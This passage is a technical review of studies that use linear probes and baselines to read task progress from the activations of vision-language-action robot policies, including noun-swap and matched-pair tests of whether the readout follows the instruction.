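One likely cause is that the tasks end at different stages. In VLABench's mahjong task, the robot only has to pick up a tile, while in the fruit task it must also put the fruit on a plate. When the gripper has just lifted the object, the fraction of the task remaining is close to 0 in the mahjong task but may be around 0.5 in the fruit task. A probe trained only on tasks where the robot picks up a tile or a playing card would therefore predict that the fruit task is nearly finished when it is about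 half done. The instruction distinguishes the two cases, but its tokens make up only a tiny part of the average that the probe takes as input.

The "unseen tasks" in these tests were new to the probe but not to the policy, which had been fine-tuned on all ten. The tests therefore do not show whether progress would be readable on a task that the policy had never been trained on.

Zhang and colleagues found that how well probes transfer to new tasks depends heavily on the benchmark. Their probes predict the value-like target, so their scores are not directly comparable with those for the remaining fraction. On LIBERO-Goal, whose tasks share one scene, the best R² for π0.5 fell from 0.74 on tasks in the probe's training data to 0.55 on other tasks. On RobotWin, another simulated benchmark, R² fell from 0.83–0.87 to between −0.78 and −0.93, depending on the layer. The rank correlation on RobotWin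 was only between 0.11 and 0.18, so the probes also lost most of the order of the frames, which an error in the overall level alone would not explain.

### What the raw-observation control can show

In the condiment test, the probe on activations had an R² of 0.807, compared with −2,627.7 for the probe on raw observations. A linear fit can fail this badly even when its inputs show progress clearly.

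Three colour images of 224 by 224 pixels contain 451,584 numbers. If a probe gives each number its own weight, fifty demonstrations supply far too few frames to determine the weights. Many sets of weights then fit the training data equally well, and some depend on tiny variations that happened to accompany the movement.

Suppose that the brightness x of one spot on the tablecloth rises from 0.50 to 0.51 during every training demonstration, because the arm's shadow moves away. The formula

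prediction = 100 · (0.51 − x)

then gives the correct remaining fraction at both ends, 1 and 0. In a new scene with a darker cloth, x might be 0.39, and the prediction becomes 12. That is an error about as large as the raw-observation probe's average. A real probe would spread its weights over many pixels, but any combination of pixels that barely changed during training can cause the same problem.

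Activations are less vulnerable to this problem because they have only 2,048 coordinates, and because a new tablecloth probably causes a much smaller relative change in a pretrained vision encoder's output than in the raw pixels. The control therefore compares how robust the two inputs are to a change of scene, as well as how much information each contains about progress. Limiting the raw-observation probe's predictions to the range from 0 to 1 would have kept its R² above roughly −6, assuming evenly spread labels. A penalty on large weights would probably have helped as well.

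More demanding baselines give the probe a stable input that either involves no robot training or contains only one obvious cue. Zhang and colleagues ran several such baselines on LIBERO-Goal with the value-like target. All the R² scores below come from the same 311,719 frames, and each is for the best-scoring layer or feature of its model.

| Input to the probe | Tasks in the probe's training data | Other tasks |
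|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| SmolVLA, a small open VLA | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projections | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| π0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| The robot's joint readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Elapsed fraction of the attempt, t/T | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Random projections, which combine their inputs using random weights and learn nothing about robots or tasks, still scored 0.56 and 0.39 on the two tests. The best π0.5 features scored 0.18 and 0.16 higher, a real improvement but a much smaller one than a comparison with −2,627.7 suggests. DINOv2, which was not trained on instructions or robot actions, came within 0.05 of π0.5 on both tests, so most of what these probes recover is available from good general-purpose image features.

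The layers that worked best support the same conclusion. π0.5's best features came from its vision encoder on both tests, and the probes for the remaining fraction similarly did best in the early layers. OpenVLA's best features came from layer 7 of its language model on tasks in the training data and from its vision encoders on the other tasks.

Elapsed time scores low on the value-like target because that target is 0 throughout every failed attempt, and elapsed time doesn't distinguish failures from successes. The same baseline would get a perfect score of 1 on the remaining fraction, 1 − t/T, because that label is computed from elapsed time.

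A network that only passed on a good description of the scene, most of it inherited from its vision encoder, could also produce an R² of 0.807, so this score does not show that the policy computed its progress.

### Other policies and action experts

Little has been published on decoding task progress from other VLAs, and even less on decoding it from action experts. Among VLAs, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the remaining fraction only in π0.5 and π0, and their later paper lists other model families and action experts as future work.

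Results conflict even for a single model, π0. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that progress could be decoded about as well from a π0 fine-tuned on VLABench as from π0.5. Zhang and colleagues' probes did badly on π0, and they suggest that its features have become too specialised for producing actions to retain much about outcomes. But π0 scored well below random projections, and its best result on new tasks came from its vision encoder, which should still describe the image, so a fault in how the features were extracted or scaled seems at least as plausible. The two experiments also used different benchmarks and labels, so they do not settle whether progress can be read from π0's activations.

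For action experts, the clearest results are about the phase of a task rather than progress on a continuous scale. MolmoBot, like π0.5, pairs a VLM with an action expert. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that a linear classifier on the expert's activations could distinguish reaching, grasping, transporting and placing with a balanced accuracy of 0.92 (chance is 0.25) in simulated houses held out from training. A classifier on the VLM's image tokens reached 0.86, so the phase was somewhat easier to read from the expert, but much of the information was already in the VLM.

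A further experiment identified one of the cues behind this result. MolmoBot normally receives two frames at a time, which lets it detect motion. When the researchers froze the arm while it was reaching, the decoded phase shifted towards grasping, and the share of steps in which the policy told the gripper to close rose by 43 percentage points. Freezing the arm during placing lowered that share by 68 points. The researchers suggest that the network treats a still arm as a sign that the next phase has begun, because the arm in the demonstrations usually stops when the gripper opens or closes. π0.5 and OpenVLA receive input only from the current moment, so they cannot use motion, but their probes could depend on other cues that usually accompany a phase.

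The same paper extends the analysis to π0.5 and MolmoAct2, a related VLA, using recordings of real robots from the DROID dataset. The four phases were decodable along an example episode in which the robot picks up a brush and hangs it on a wall. The labels for that episode came entirely from the gripper's measured opening. For example, reaching lasts until the gripper starts to close, and transporting lasts while it stays closed. Reaching and transporting occupied separate regions of activation space in both models. However, the gripper is open in one phase and closed in the other, and π0.5 receives the gripper's opening as part of its input, so the separation in π0.5 could come from that number alone.

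*EmboEagle* (2026), a system that calls a separate VLM only when a robot needs new guidance, offers some indirect evidence that action experts encode task progress. It compares a frozen action expert's activations before and after each chunk of actions, and uses the difference to distinguish routine progress from a stall or a change of stage. Combined with the text of the current subtask, this difference gave an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.925 for the subtask text with features of the current image and 0.665 for the text alone. However, the image-based version used only one point in time, while the version based on the action expert used two. A comparison between images from before and after the chunk would be needed to tell whether the advantage comes from the action expert or from the second point in time.

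## Does the progress signal come from robot training or from the pretrained backbone?

Much of the progress signal is already in the pretrained backbone. Robot training makes the readout more accurate, at least in π0.5. No published comparison shows a clear further gain from fine-tuning on the target tasks. How much robot training adds is less certain, because it varies with the label, the benchmark and the method used to read the activations. One paper even seems to find no progress information in a pretrained VLM.

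### The same demonstrations at successive training stages

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran VLABench demonstrations through four models: PaliGemma, π0.5 after robot pretraining only, and versions of π0 and π0.5 fine-tuned on VLABench. For each model, they fitted probes on 100 demonstrations from each of four tasks and tested them on 50 more per task. The probes could read progress from all four models, but they did substantially better on the three robot policies than on PaliGemma, and about equally well on each of the three.

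According to the paper's abstract, the signal is present in PaliGemma before any training on robot data, while the body concludes that large-scale robot pretraining established it. "Established" is too strong, because a probe can already find the signal in PaliGemma. The comparison supports the weaker claim that robot pretraining improved the signal and that fine-tuning on VLABench did not noticeably improve it further.

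The improvement probably does not come from the joint state in π0.5's text input, even though the probe could use it to locate the arm. π0's backbone does not receive the joint state, and π0 did about as well.

It is harder to say which part of robot training helped. π0.5 after robot pretraining had not yet trained on VLABench, so progress can be readable without training on these particular scenes. But its pretraining included subtask labels, which may have helped. π0's backbone learned only from errors in the predicted actions, but the π0 in this comparison had also been fine-tuned on VLABench. A π0 checkpoint from before that fine-tuning would have had neither subtask labels nor VLABench training, but Bhardwaj and colleagues did not include one. If such a checkpoint also beat PaliGemma, action prediction would be the likely cause.

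### Robot videos without robot actions

The later *Progress Probes P²* measures the gap and adds a comparison with Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter VLM that estimates task progress but does not control a robot. Robometer was trained on videos of successful and failed attempts by many robots. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear probe to the activations of the released model and of a version trained further on 300 successful and 300 failed VLABench attempts. They tested every probe on successful rollouts of π0.5.

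| Model whose activations the probe reads | What it learned from | R² |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | images and text | 0.69 |
| Robometer, as released | also robot videos | 0.63 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | also 600 VLABench attempts | 0.76 |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | images, text, robot actions, 5,000 VLABench demonstrations | 0.83 |

If the labels are spread evenly, PaliGemma's score corresponds to a typical error of 16% of the task, and π0.5's to 12%. The improvement is useful, but PaliGemma achieves most of π0.5's accuracy without any robot training.

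Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that robot data help only if they include actions, because Robometer was trained on videos of robots and still scored below PaliGemma. They suggest that learning to predict actions improves a policy's representations of its own progress.

The table only partly supports this. Robometer is a different and larger model than PaliGemma, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.63 may come from the underlying VLM or from how the probe averages its tokens. Comparing Robometer before and after fine-tuning avoids that problem. Fine-tuning it on VLABench images with progress and success labels, without training it to produce actions, raised R² by 0.13. That is about as much as the 0.14 gain from PaliGemma to π0.5, which includes all of π0.5's robot training.

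π0.5 had also trained on thousands of VLABench demonstrations, while PaliGemma had seen none. Its advantage here combines practice at predicting actions with familiarity with the scenes. The earlier result for π0.5 before fine-tuning suggests that familiarity is not essential, but that result comes from recorded demonstrations, not rollouts. A PaliGemma trained on the same VLABench images, with captions instead of actions, would separate the two.

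### How much is left to explain on LIBERO-Goal

Zhang and colleagues compared a wider range of models, using their value-like target on 1,400 attempts at LIBERO-Goal tasks. They first rescaled every feature by its mean and spread in the training data. They then fitted a ridge probe, a linear probe that pays a penalty for large weights:

minimise Σ (v_t − w·z_t − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The penalty strength λ was chosen by cross-validation. One test held out whole groups of attempts at tasks that were also in the probe's training data, and a harder test held out whole tasks.

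Subtracting the scores of random projections (0.56 and 0.39) shows how much each model's learned features added.

| Features | Robot training? | Gain in R², tasks in the probe's training data | Gain in R², other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | yes | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| π0.5 | yes | +0.18 | +0.16 |
| SmolVLA | no, its VLM stayed frozen | +0.15 | +0.13 |
| DINOv2 | no | +0.13 | +0.12 |
| CLIP | no | +0.12 | +0.12 |
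| π0 | yes | −0.25 | −0.32 |
| Joint readings | not a model | −0.36 | −0.28 |

DINOv2 achieves about three quarters of π0.5's gain on both tests, leaving an R² difference of roughly 0.05 that robot training could explain. SmolVLA's features score 0.01 to 0.02 above DINOv2's, even though they come from a VLM that stayed frozen while the action expert trained on robot data.

Even the 0.05 difference may not come from robot training. π0.5's best features came from its vision encoder, which began as SigLIP, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the original SigLIP. SigLIP might already have been better than DINOv2 at this task before robot training. They also reported the best of several layers for each VLA but used only one set of features each for DINOv2 and CLIP, which gave the VLAs more chances to score well. Running π0.5's vision encoder and the original SigLIP on the same frames would directly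 test whether robot training made the difference.

π0's conflicting results make it a poor guide in either direction. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA made with a newer fine-tuning recipe, scored within 0.002 of OpenVLA on both tests. That fits the finding that fine-tuning adds little, though it concerns a different label.

LIBERO-Goal may also make general image features look unusually good, because all its tasks take place in one scene. On two other simulated benchmarks, probes on robot policies transferred poorly to new tasks. OpenVLA's R² on CALVIN-D fell from 0.30 to 0.04, and its rank correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.34. On RobotWin, π0.5's R² on new tasks was negative at every layer tested. These results are evidence against the idea that robot training gives all tasks a common linear scale of progress. They do not show whether robot training helps more when scenes vary, because Zhang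 and colleagues report no DINOv2 or CLIP scores for either benchmark.

### A test that finds almost nothing in the pretrained model

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They replayed the same robot movements in different kitchens of RoboCasa-Kitchen, a simulated benchmark, and recorded a VLM's activations. They aligned the recordings in time and divided the shared timeline into 32 phases. They then assigned each frame they classified to the most common phase among the five stored frames with the closest activations.

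This method identified the kitchen layout with 99.6 per cent accuracy but the phase with only 1.2 per cent. With 32 equally common phases, guessing would be right 3.1 per cent of the time, so the phase accuracy is slightly below chance. A small or unevenly divided test set could explain the shortfall. Kim and colleagues infer that the pretrained activations hold almost no information about task progress.

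The tables don't name the pretrained VLM, but it is probably not PaliGemma, because the paper's default policy is NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, whose VLM derives from Eagle 2.5. Part of the conflict could therefore come from using different models.

The two percentages are also less comparable than they look. The four layouts, such as kitchens with a stove directly in front of the robot, correspond to clusters that Kim and colleagues had seen in a plot of the same pretrained activations. Frames in a cluster are close together by definition, so a nearest-neighbour method was bound to identify the clusters.

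The phase test is much stricter, because an answer one phase too early counts as wrong. If a probe's errors follow a bell curve, about 8 per cent of its estimates would fall in the correct phase out of 32 at an R² of 0.69, and about 10 per cent at an R² of 0.83. Both are well above 1.2 per cent, so strictness accounts for only part of the difference.

Kim and colleagues repeated the measurement after robot training. Their method, RS-CL, adds a training objective that makes two frames' activations more similar when the arm's position is similar in both.

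| Input to the classifier | Layout | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained VLM | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| After training on actions | not reported | 20.3% |
| After training on actions with RS-CL | 93.6% | 22.9% |
| The robot's own state (the gripper's position, rotation and opening) | 53.1% | 25.6% |

The second row is evidence that the pretrained VLM did encode the phase. In the paper's standard set-up, the VLM stays frozen during robot training, which updates only the action decoder and a small adapter that connects the VLM to it. The adapter's sole input is the VLM's output. If the measured policies follow this design, the adapter's information about where the arm is must already be in the frozen VLM's output, and the adapter makes it a larger part of its own output. However, the adapter is a nonlinear network that uses all the tokens, so its success does not prove that a linear probe on averaged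 activations would also work.

The last row shows how closely this phase label follows the arm's position. The robot's own state gives the highest accuracy because the movements are the same in every kitchen. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the joint readings are among the worst predictors because the label there also depends on whether the attempt succeeds. Calling both labels "progress" hides this difference, which could explain why robot training seems to matter a great deal for one and little for the other.

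### Readable information and dominant information

A linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier can produce different results from the same activations. The probe can give a large weight to a coordinate that hardly varies. The classifier uses the distance between whole activations, so a coordinate that varies a lot can hide the effect of one that varies little.

Suppose each activation has two coordinates. The first describes the look of the kitchen and varies between 1 and 5 for reasons unrelated to the task. The second is one tenth of the remaining fraction, so it varies only between 0 and 0.1. Five stored frames are:

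- (4, 0.100), with a remaining fraction of 1.00
- (1, 0.075), with 0.75
- (3, 0.050), with 0.50
- (5, 0.025), with 0.25
- (2, 0.000), with 0.00

A linear probe fitted to these frames has a weight of 0 on the first coordinate and 10 on the second. The table shows the results of this probe and a single-nearest-neighbour classifier on three frames from a new kitchen.

| New frame | True remaining fraction | Linear probe | Label of the nearest stored frame |
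|---|---|---|---|
| (2.1, 0.10) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (4.1, 0.05) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (1.2, 0.00) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The probe's predictions are exact, but the classifier is wrong every time. The first frame's closest match is the stored frame at (2, 0), which looks similar but comes from the end of the task.

If training multiplies the second coordinate by 100 and leaves the first unchanged, the new frames become (2.1, 10), (4.1, 5) and (1.2, 0), and the nearest stored frame has the right label in all three cases. A refitted probe makes the same predictions as before, using a weight of 0.1 instead of 10 on that coordinate. Nearest-neighbour accuracy therefore rises from 0% to 100% even though the activations contain no new information.

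The share of variance that a feature explains can measure this difference. This measure predicts the activations from the label, whereas a probe predicts the label from the activations. In the example, the remaining fraction explains 0.06 per cent of the variance before the stretching and 86 per cent after it, while the probe's R² is 1 both times.

Trained networks do develop such imbalances. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on 32 binary inputs to output two unrelated features. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature explained far more of the variance in its last hidden layer. A plot of that layer's activations along the two directions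 with the most variance showed two clusters, divided entirely by the easy feature. Someone who saw only that plot would have concluded that the network did not compute the hard feature.

Kim and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from a similar plot, in which the pretrained activations clustered by kitchen. *Representation biases* (2025) warns more generally that methods based on the main directions of variance, or on overall similarity, highlight only some of the features a system uses.

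The order of learning also matters. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. It disappeared only when they also counted all the variance related to the hard feature's four inputs, because a network can store a complex feature in pieces. Task progress could be stored this way too. A policy may encode the pear's position and the state of the grip quite strongly, while overall progress, which a probe computes from them, explains little variance. A VLM also learns what kitchens look like long before robot training, so appearance would tend to keep explaining more variance than progress. However, the small networks in these experiments are very different from a VLA, and Lampinen and colleagues found settings in which the biases shrank or reversed.

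The difference between readable and dominant information may also explain some of π0.5's advantage over PaliGemma. A probe that multiplies a faint coordinate by 10 also multiplies any disturbance in it by 10. If a lighting change shifted the second coordinate by 0.02, the probe's estimate would move by 0.2 before the stretching but only 0.002 after it. Robot training could therefore raise a linear probe's R² on new frames just by making existing information more prominent.

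It would also make that information easier to learn from few examples, which might partly explain why the studies disagree about the size of the effect. *Progress Probes P²* used 300 demonstrations to fit and validate its probes and found a gap of 0.14 between π0.5 and PaliGemma. Zhang and colleagues used 1,400 attempts and found a gap of 0.05 between π0.5 and DINOv2, though with a different label and benchmark. Fitting probes to PaliGemma and π0.5 on more and more demonstrations would test this explanation. If PaliGemma's score rises to match π0.5's, robot training mainly made the progress information easier to find.

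## Does the readout follow the instruction, or only the scene and the elapsed time?

An ordinary progress probe follows the scene and hardly responds to the instruction. Bhardwaj and colleagues reran frames from recorded VLABench demonstrations through the fine-tuned π0.5 with the same images and joint angles but a different noun in the instruction, so that "put the pear onto the plate" became "put the apple onto the plate". As the arm carries the pear to the plate, the pear task nears its end while the apple task has not begun, so a probe that tracks progress on the instructed task should give a different curve for each instruction. The layer-0 probe, which predicted the remaining fraction with an R² of 0.95, gave nearly the same curve for both.

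### Why averaged, unmixed tokens cannot show progress on the named task

Before any attention layer, each image token depends only on its image and each text token only on its own piece of text. If a linear probe reads the average of these tokens, its prediction is a sum of two separate terms:

prediction = G(images, joint state) + H(instruction).

Suppose that "pear" and "apple" are one token each, with vectors u_pear and u_apple, and that there are n tokens in all. Swapping the nouns then changes the prediction by

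H(apple) − H(pear) = w·(u_apple − u_pear)/n,

which is the same number in every frame. The correct difference is 0 in the first frame, when neither task has begun, and 1 in the last, when the pear is on the plate and the apple is not.

No choice of H can produce that. Suppose G falls from 1 to 0 during the pear demonstration and H(pear) is 0. For the readout to be 1 at the last frame under the apple instruction, H(apple) has to be 1. But then the readout is 2 at the first frame, and a demonstration in which the robot puts the apple on the plate ends at 1 instead of 0. The shift is also likely to be small, because n is about 800 and only one token changes.

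This argument applies if "layer 0" is the input to Gemma's first block. The experiments number the 18 layers from 0 to 17, so "layer 0" could also mean that block's output. In that case, the probe could in principle respond to a combination of noun and scene, but its training did not require it to learn one, because every instruction in the training data matched the demonstration.

### A probe trained on changed instructions

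Bhardwaj and colleagues then added swapped instructions to the training data. Every swapped frame got the label 1, meaning no progress on the named task. They found that adding these labels was not enough, because the probe could reduce its error by raising all its predictions, and its outputs for the two instructions barely separated. They therefore trained a linear probe φ at layer 10 on pairs:

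1. For each frame, they ran π0.5 with the original instruction and with at least five others that named a different target. Averaging the tokens gave the activation z_t for the original instruction and z'_t for a swapped one.
2. They penalised the probe unless its output for the swapped instruction was higher by a margin m(t). The penalty is [m(t) + φ(z_t) − φ(z'_t)]², or 0 if the expression in brackets is negative. The margin grows from 0.5 at the start of the demonstration to 2.5 at the end.
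3. They added an "anchor" loss, because the penalty concerns only the difference between two outputs and leaves their level free. A sigmoid function converts each output to a number between 0 and 1, and the anchor pulls that number towards its label.

Suppose the outputs in the last frame are −1.5 for the pear instruction and 0.5 for the apple instruction. They differ by 2, which is 0.5 short of the margin, so the penalty is 0.25. The sigmoid converts the outputs to 0.18 and 0.62. The anchor then pulls the pear reading down towards 0 and the apple reading up towards 1.

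For the original instructions, the anchor uses a sharpened label, σ((τ − 0.5)/0.12), where τ is the remaining fraction and σ is the sigmoid. This maps τ = 0.75 to 0.89 and τ = 0.25 to 0.11. Sharpening raised the best R² from about 0.24 to about 0.34.

The resulting probe responds to the noun. Its reading stays near 1 when the instruction is swapped, but falls over the course of the demonstration when the instruction is the original. The average gap between the two readings was about 0.30 from the middle layers onwards, except for a drop at the last layer. That is about 60 per cent of the 0.5 average gap that a probe matching its labels exactly would show.

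Accuracy drops a lot. At layer 10, the R² on original instructions is 0.33. If the labels are evenly spread, that corresponds to a typical error of about 0.24, compared with an error of 0.065 for the layer-0 probe. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the drop to the rough labels for swapped instructions and to weaker progress information at layer 10. They do not report how an ordinary probe at layer 10 responds to the noun swap, so the two curves they compare differ in both layer and training method.

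At layers 0 to 4, contrastive training produced almost no gap and an R² below 0, even though an ordinary probe reaches 0.95 at layer 0. A probe that cannot distinguish the two instructions must predict a single value for a frame with two labels, 1 − t/T and 1. The prediction that minimises squared error is halfway between them, which for evenly spread labels gives an R² of exactly 0 on the original instructions. The low scores therefore result from fitting both labels with one prediction and do not mean that the early layers lack information about progress.

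These results also make it less important how the layers are numbered. On either reading of "layer 0", attention has mixed the tokens several times by layer 4, yet the averaged activation still doesn't support a readout that depends on the instruction. Such a readout becomes possible around layers 5 and 6. A linear probe cannot multiply noun information by scene information, so the network must have combined them by then.

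In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found traces of this combination in the image tokens of a π0.5 model fine-tuned on LIBERO. They changed only the name of the requested object and measured how much each image token's attention keys and values changed. The keys of tokens showing either of the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the keys of other image tokens (median over tasks, depending on the layers). In π0, the keys of the object tokens changed only about half as much as the others. So in π0.5 the object's name affects the image tokens, which make up most of the average that a progress probe reads.

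### Progress on the named task or a mismatch between words and scene?

The contrastive probe could pass its test without measuring progress on the named task. Because every swapped frame has the label 1, the probe would only need to follow the scene when the instruction matches it and output 1 otherwise. The margin rewards this in the first frame, where it requires a difference of 0.5 although neither task has begun.

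Other instructions and scenes would separate the two possibilities. In each row below, the arm holds the pear halfway to the plate.

| Instruction | Readout of the scene alone | Scene readout plus mismatch detector | Progress on the named task (fraction remaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pear onto the plate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Apple onto the plate | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Pear into the bowl | 0.5 | 1 | about 0.5 |
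| Apple onto the plate, where it already lies | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The published test covers only the first two rows, where the mismatch detector and the progress readout agree. Changing the destination would be an easy next step, because it needs no new recordings and the right answer is fairly clear until the arm heads toward one of the two places.

A mismatch detector could work in several ways. It might compare the named fruit with the one the arm is approaching, which is at least relevant to progress. It might check whether the named fruit is in view at all, since the swaps, as described, don't require it to be. Or it might react to an unfamiliar combination of scene and instruction, because π0.5 had been fine-tuned on these demonstrations with their original wording. Repeating the test on demonstrations that the policy never trained on, with all the named objects in view, would rule out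 the last two.

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is strongly decodable, which by their definition requires the same probe to handle changed inputs without retraining. But the contrastive probe was trained on noun swaps before it was tested on them. The result shows that layer 10 contains a usable signal about the fit between noun and scene. Training a probe on noun swaps and testing it on a different kind of change, such as a new destination, would come closer to meeting the definition.

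### Words that the activations register and the arm does not follow

The policy itself mostly ignored the swapped noun. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the fine-tuned π0.5 on VLABench's fruit task after changing the fruit named in the instruction, for instance from pear to peach, with both in the scene. In 10 of 10 episodes, it reached for the original fruit. Ten episodes are too few to rule out exceptions, because a policy that followed the new noun a quarter of the time would still ignore it in all ten about 6 per cent of the time.

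A second test kept the instruction but swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object. The policy grasped the named fruit in its new position in 3 of 18 episodes. It may have reached for the correct fruit slightly more often than that, because the simulator's score doesn't distinguish reaching for the wrong object from failing to grasp the right one.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (*Encoded but Not in Control*, 2026) ran a larger version of the noun swap on π0.5 and NVIDIA's VLA GR00T N1.7. They recorded which object the arm clearly approached or tried to manipulate.

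| Policy and setting | Original target | Newly named object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 86.5% | 13.0% |
| π0.5, real robot | 80.8% | 10.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 96.5% | 1.3% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 94.2% | 4.2% |

Earlier work describes similar behaviour. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), policies still tended to carry out the original task when the instruction named a different object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a policy made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters, and grasped at the usual spot after the experimenters removed the object.

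The words do affect the actions. When Jiang and colleagues gave π0.5 unrelated sentences, its success fell from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent on LIBERO-Object and from 98.0 to 11.7 per cent on LIBERO-Goal. The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so only the instruction shows which one to do, and 11.7 per cent is close to the 10 per cent expected from choosing a task at random. π0.5 can therefore use an instruction when the scene does not determine the task.

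The instruction's wording can also send the arm to the wrong place. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that when an object is moved and the arm still goes to its old spot, the cause could be the scene or an association between the object's name and that spot. To separate these explanations, they left the scene unchanged and asked for an object that had stood somewhere else in its own demonstrations. π0.5 first closed its gripper at the named object's usual place in 157 of 200 episodes, at the original task's place in 36, and on the named object itself in 2. OpenVLA-OFT went to the original task's place in all 100 of its episodes.

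The layout of LIBERO-Object may partly explain why this seems to contradict the 86.5 per cent in the table. Each target stands in one of only two places in its demonstrations, so many of the swapped nouns name an object whose usual place is where the original target now stands. An arm that goes there because of the new noun still counts as choosing the original target. The same could be true of the 10 out of 10 on VLABench if the target fruits usually stood in similar positions.

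Jiang and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the named object from π0.5's activations, and these were almost perfectly accurate. The probes could have succeeded even if the network never located the object, because they read an average over the instruction's tokens, including the noun, and the rest of the sentence was always the same. Each layer adds to a token's vector without replacing it, so the noun's identity could persist through the layers. The contrastive probe depends on how the noun relates to the scene, so it is better evidence that the network processes the noun.

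The attention patterns fit this picture, with exceptions. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the instruction changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the object's name stays on the tomato sauce. Zhang, Li and colleagues averaged over 50 frames with changed instructions and found the opposite pattern in π0.5, where attention was 4.5 times the image average on the named object but only 1.0 times the average at the original task's location. They also found little preference for the right name with some objects, including BBQ sauce, so Jiang and colleagues' example may not be typical.

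When the contrastive readout stays near 1 ("not yet begun") while the arm carries on with the old task, the policy is probably not using that signal to decide when to move to the next step. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 completed the original task in 69.5 per cent of trials despite the new noun in the instruction. A policy that timed its grasp and release by that signal should have hesitated or started again. The behaviour and the readout come from different benchmarks, so recording both in the same rollouts would make this argument much stronger. The mismatch is still useful to someone supervising the robot, because the contrastive readout would show no progress when the robot carries the wrong fruit, whereas an ordinary probe would show the task as nearly finished.

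### Attempts compared at the same moment

The noun swap gives only limited evidence that the probe reads more than elapsed time. Bhardwaj and colleagues regard the contrastive result as partial evidence of this, because two readings from the same moment differ. But a readout of time based on the arm's position, combined with a mismatch detector, would produce the same result.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues tested for the time shortcut with matched pairs of frames, which come from the same LIBERO-Goal task and timestep but have value-like labels that differ by at least 0.20. The table shows the share of pairs that a probe on π0.5 ordered correctly.

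| Task | Pairs | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 1,053 | 92.31% |
| Push the plate | 1,892 | 94.56% |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 1,660 | 95.06% |
| All three | 4,605 | 94.22% |

Shuffling the labels within pairs gave an accuracy of 50.05 per cent, but any probe would score about 50 per cent on this check. Zhang, Nie and colleagues repeated the test on two layers of π0.5, with five random seeds for each. Accuracy ranged from 89.58 to 94.22 per cent, so the headline figure comes from the best of the ten runs. The mean, 92.16 per cent, is a fairer summary. The pairs may also include attempts used to fit the probe, since the description of the test doesn't restrict them to held-out attempts. If so, accuracy on new attempts could be lower.

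The result rules out a probe that relies only on the task and the elapsed time, but the probe could still be using simple visual cues. Suppose that at frame 80 of the wine task, one robot holds the bottle above the rack and another has knocked it over. An image encoder with no robot training could rank these frames correctly. Pairs like this are probably common, because every frame of a failed attempt has a label of 0, while any frame within 160 steps of success has a label of at least 0.20. Most successful attempts took fewer than 150 steps, so all of their frames have labels of at least 0.20.

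Zhang, Nie and colleagues report the matched-pair test only for π0.5, although the image-only DINOv2 nearly matched its R² on the same label. If DINOv2 also ordered over 90 per cent of the pairs correctly, the test would show that the scene reveals how an attempt is going, but little about what robot training adds. Joint readings would also be a useful baseline, because the arms in fast and slow attempts are in different positions at the same timestep.

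It would also help to know the probe's accuracy at different moments in an attempt. At the first frame of a successful 100-frame attempt, the label is 0.37, compared with 0 for a failed attempt, even though the two scenes may look almost the same. High accuracy at that frame would mean that the probe can predict the outcome from subtle features of the starting position, whereas high accuracy only later would mean that it recognises visible successes and mistakes. The pooled figures don't distinguish these cases.

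### Changing the goal under the same probe

Zhang, Nie and colleagues also replaced the instruction with one for another LIBERO-Goal task while keeping the images fixed. They first checked that the score from a probe on π0.5's vision encoder did not change in any of 14,080 pairs, which had to be true because that encoder doesn't receive the instruction. π0.5's best R² on the value-like label, 0.74, came from the same encoder, so the best readout of success on this benchmark doesn't depend on the instruction. This is possible even though ten tasks share one scene, because the robot's movements usually reveal which task it is attempting.

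Probes on the language model's layers can respond to the instruction, and their scores did change when the instruction changed. A probe that reads out success at the named task should usually give successful attempts a higher score with the original instruction. For failed attempts, the correct label is 0 with either instruction.

| Probe on π0.5 | Mean score change (original minus swapped) | Original goal scored higher |
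|---|---|---|
| Final layer, seed 7 | +0.12 | 53.7% |
| Final layer, seed 17 | −0.08 | 45.5% |
| Layer 8, seed 7 | −0.02 | 37.1% |

Results varied widely between tasks, which the overall averages don't show. For the first probe in the table, the original goal scored higher in 9 per cent of pairs for opening the top drawer, but in 91 per cent for putting the wine bottle on the rack. The mean changes for these two tasks were −1.40 and +1.24, both larger in magnitude than the label's full range of 0 to 1.

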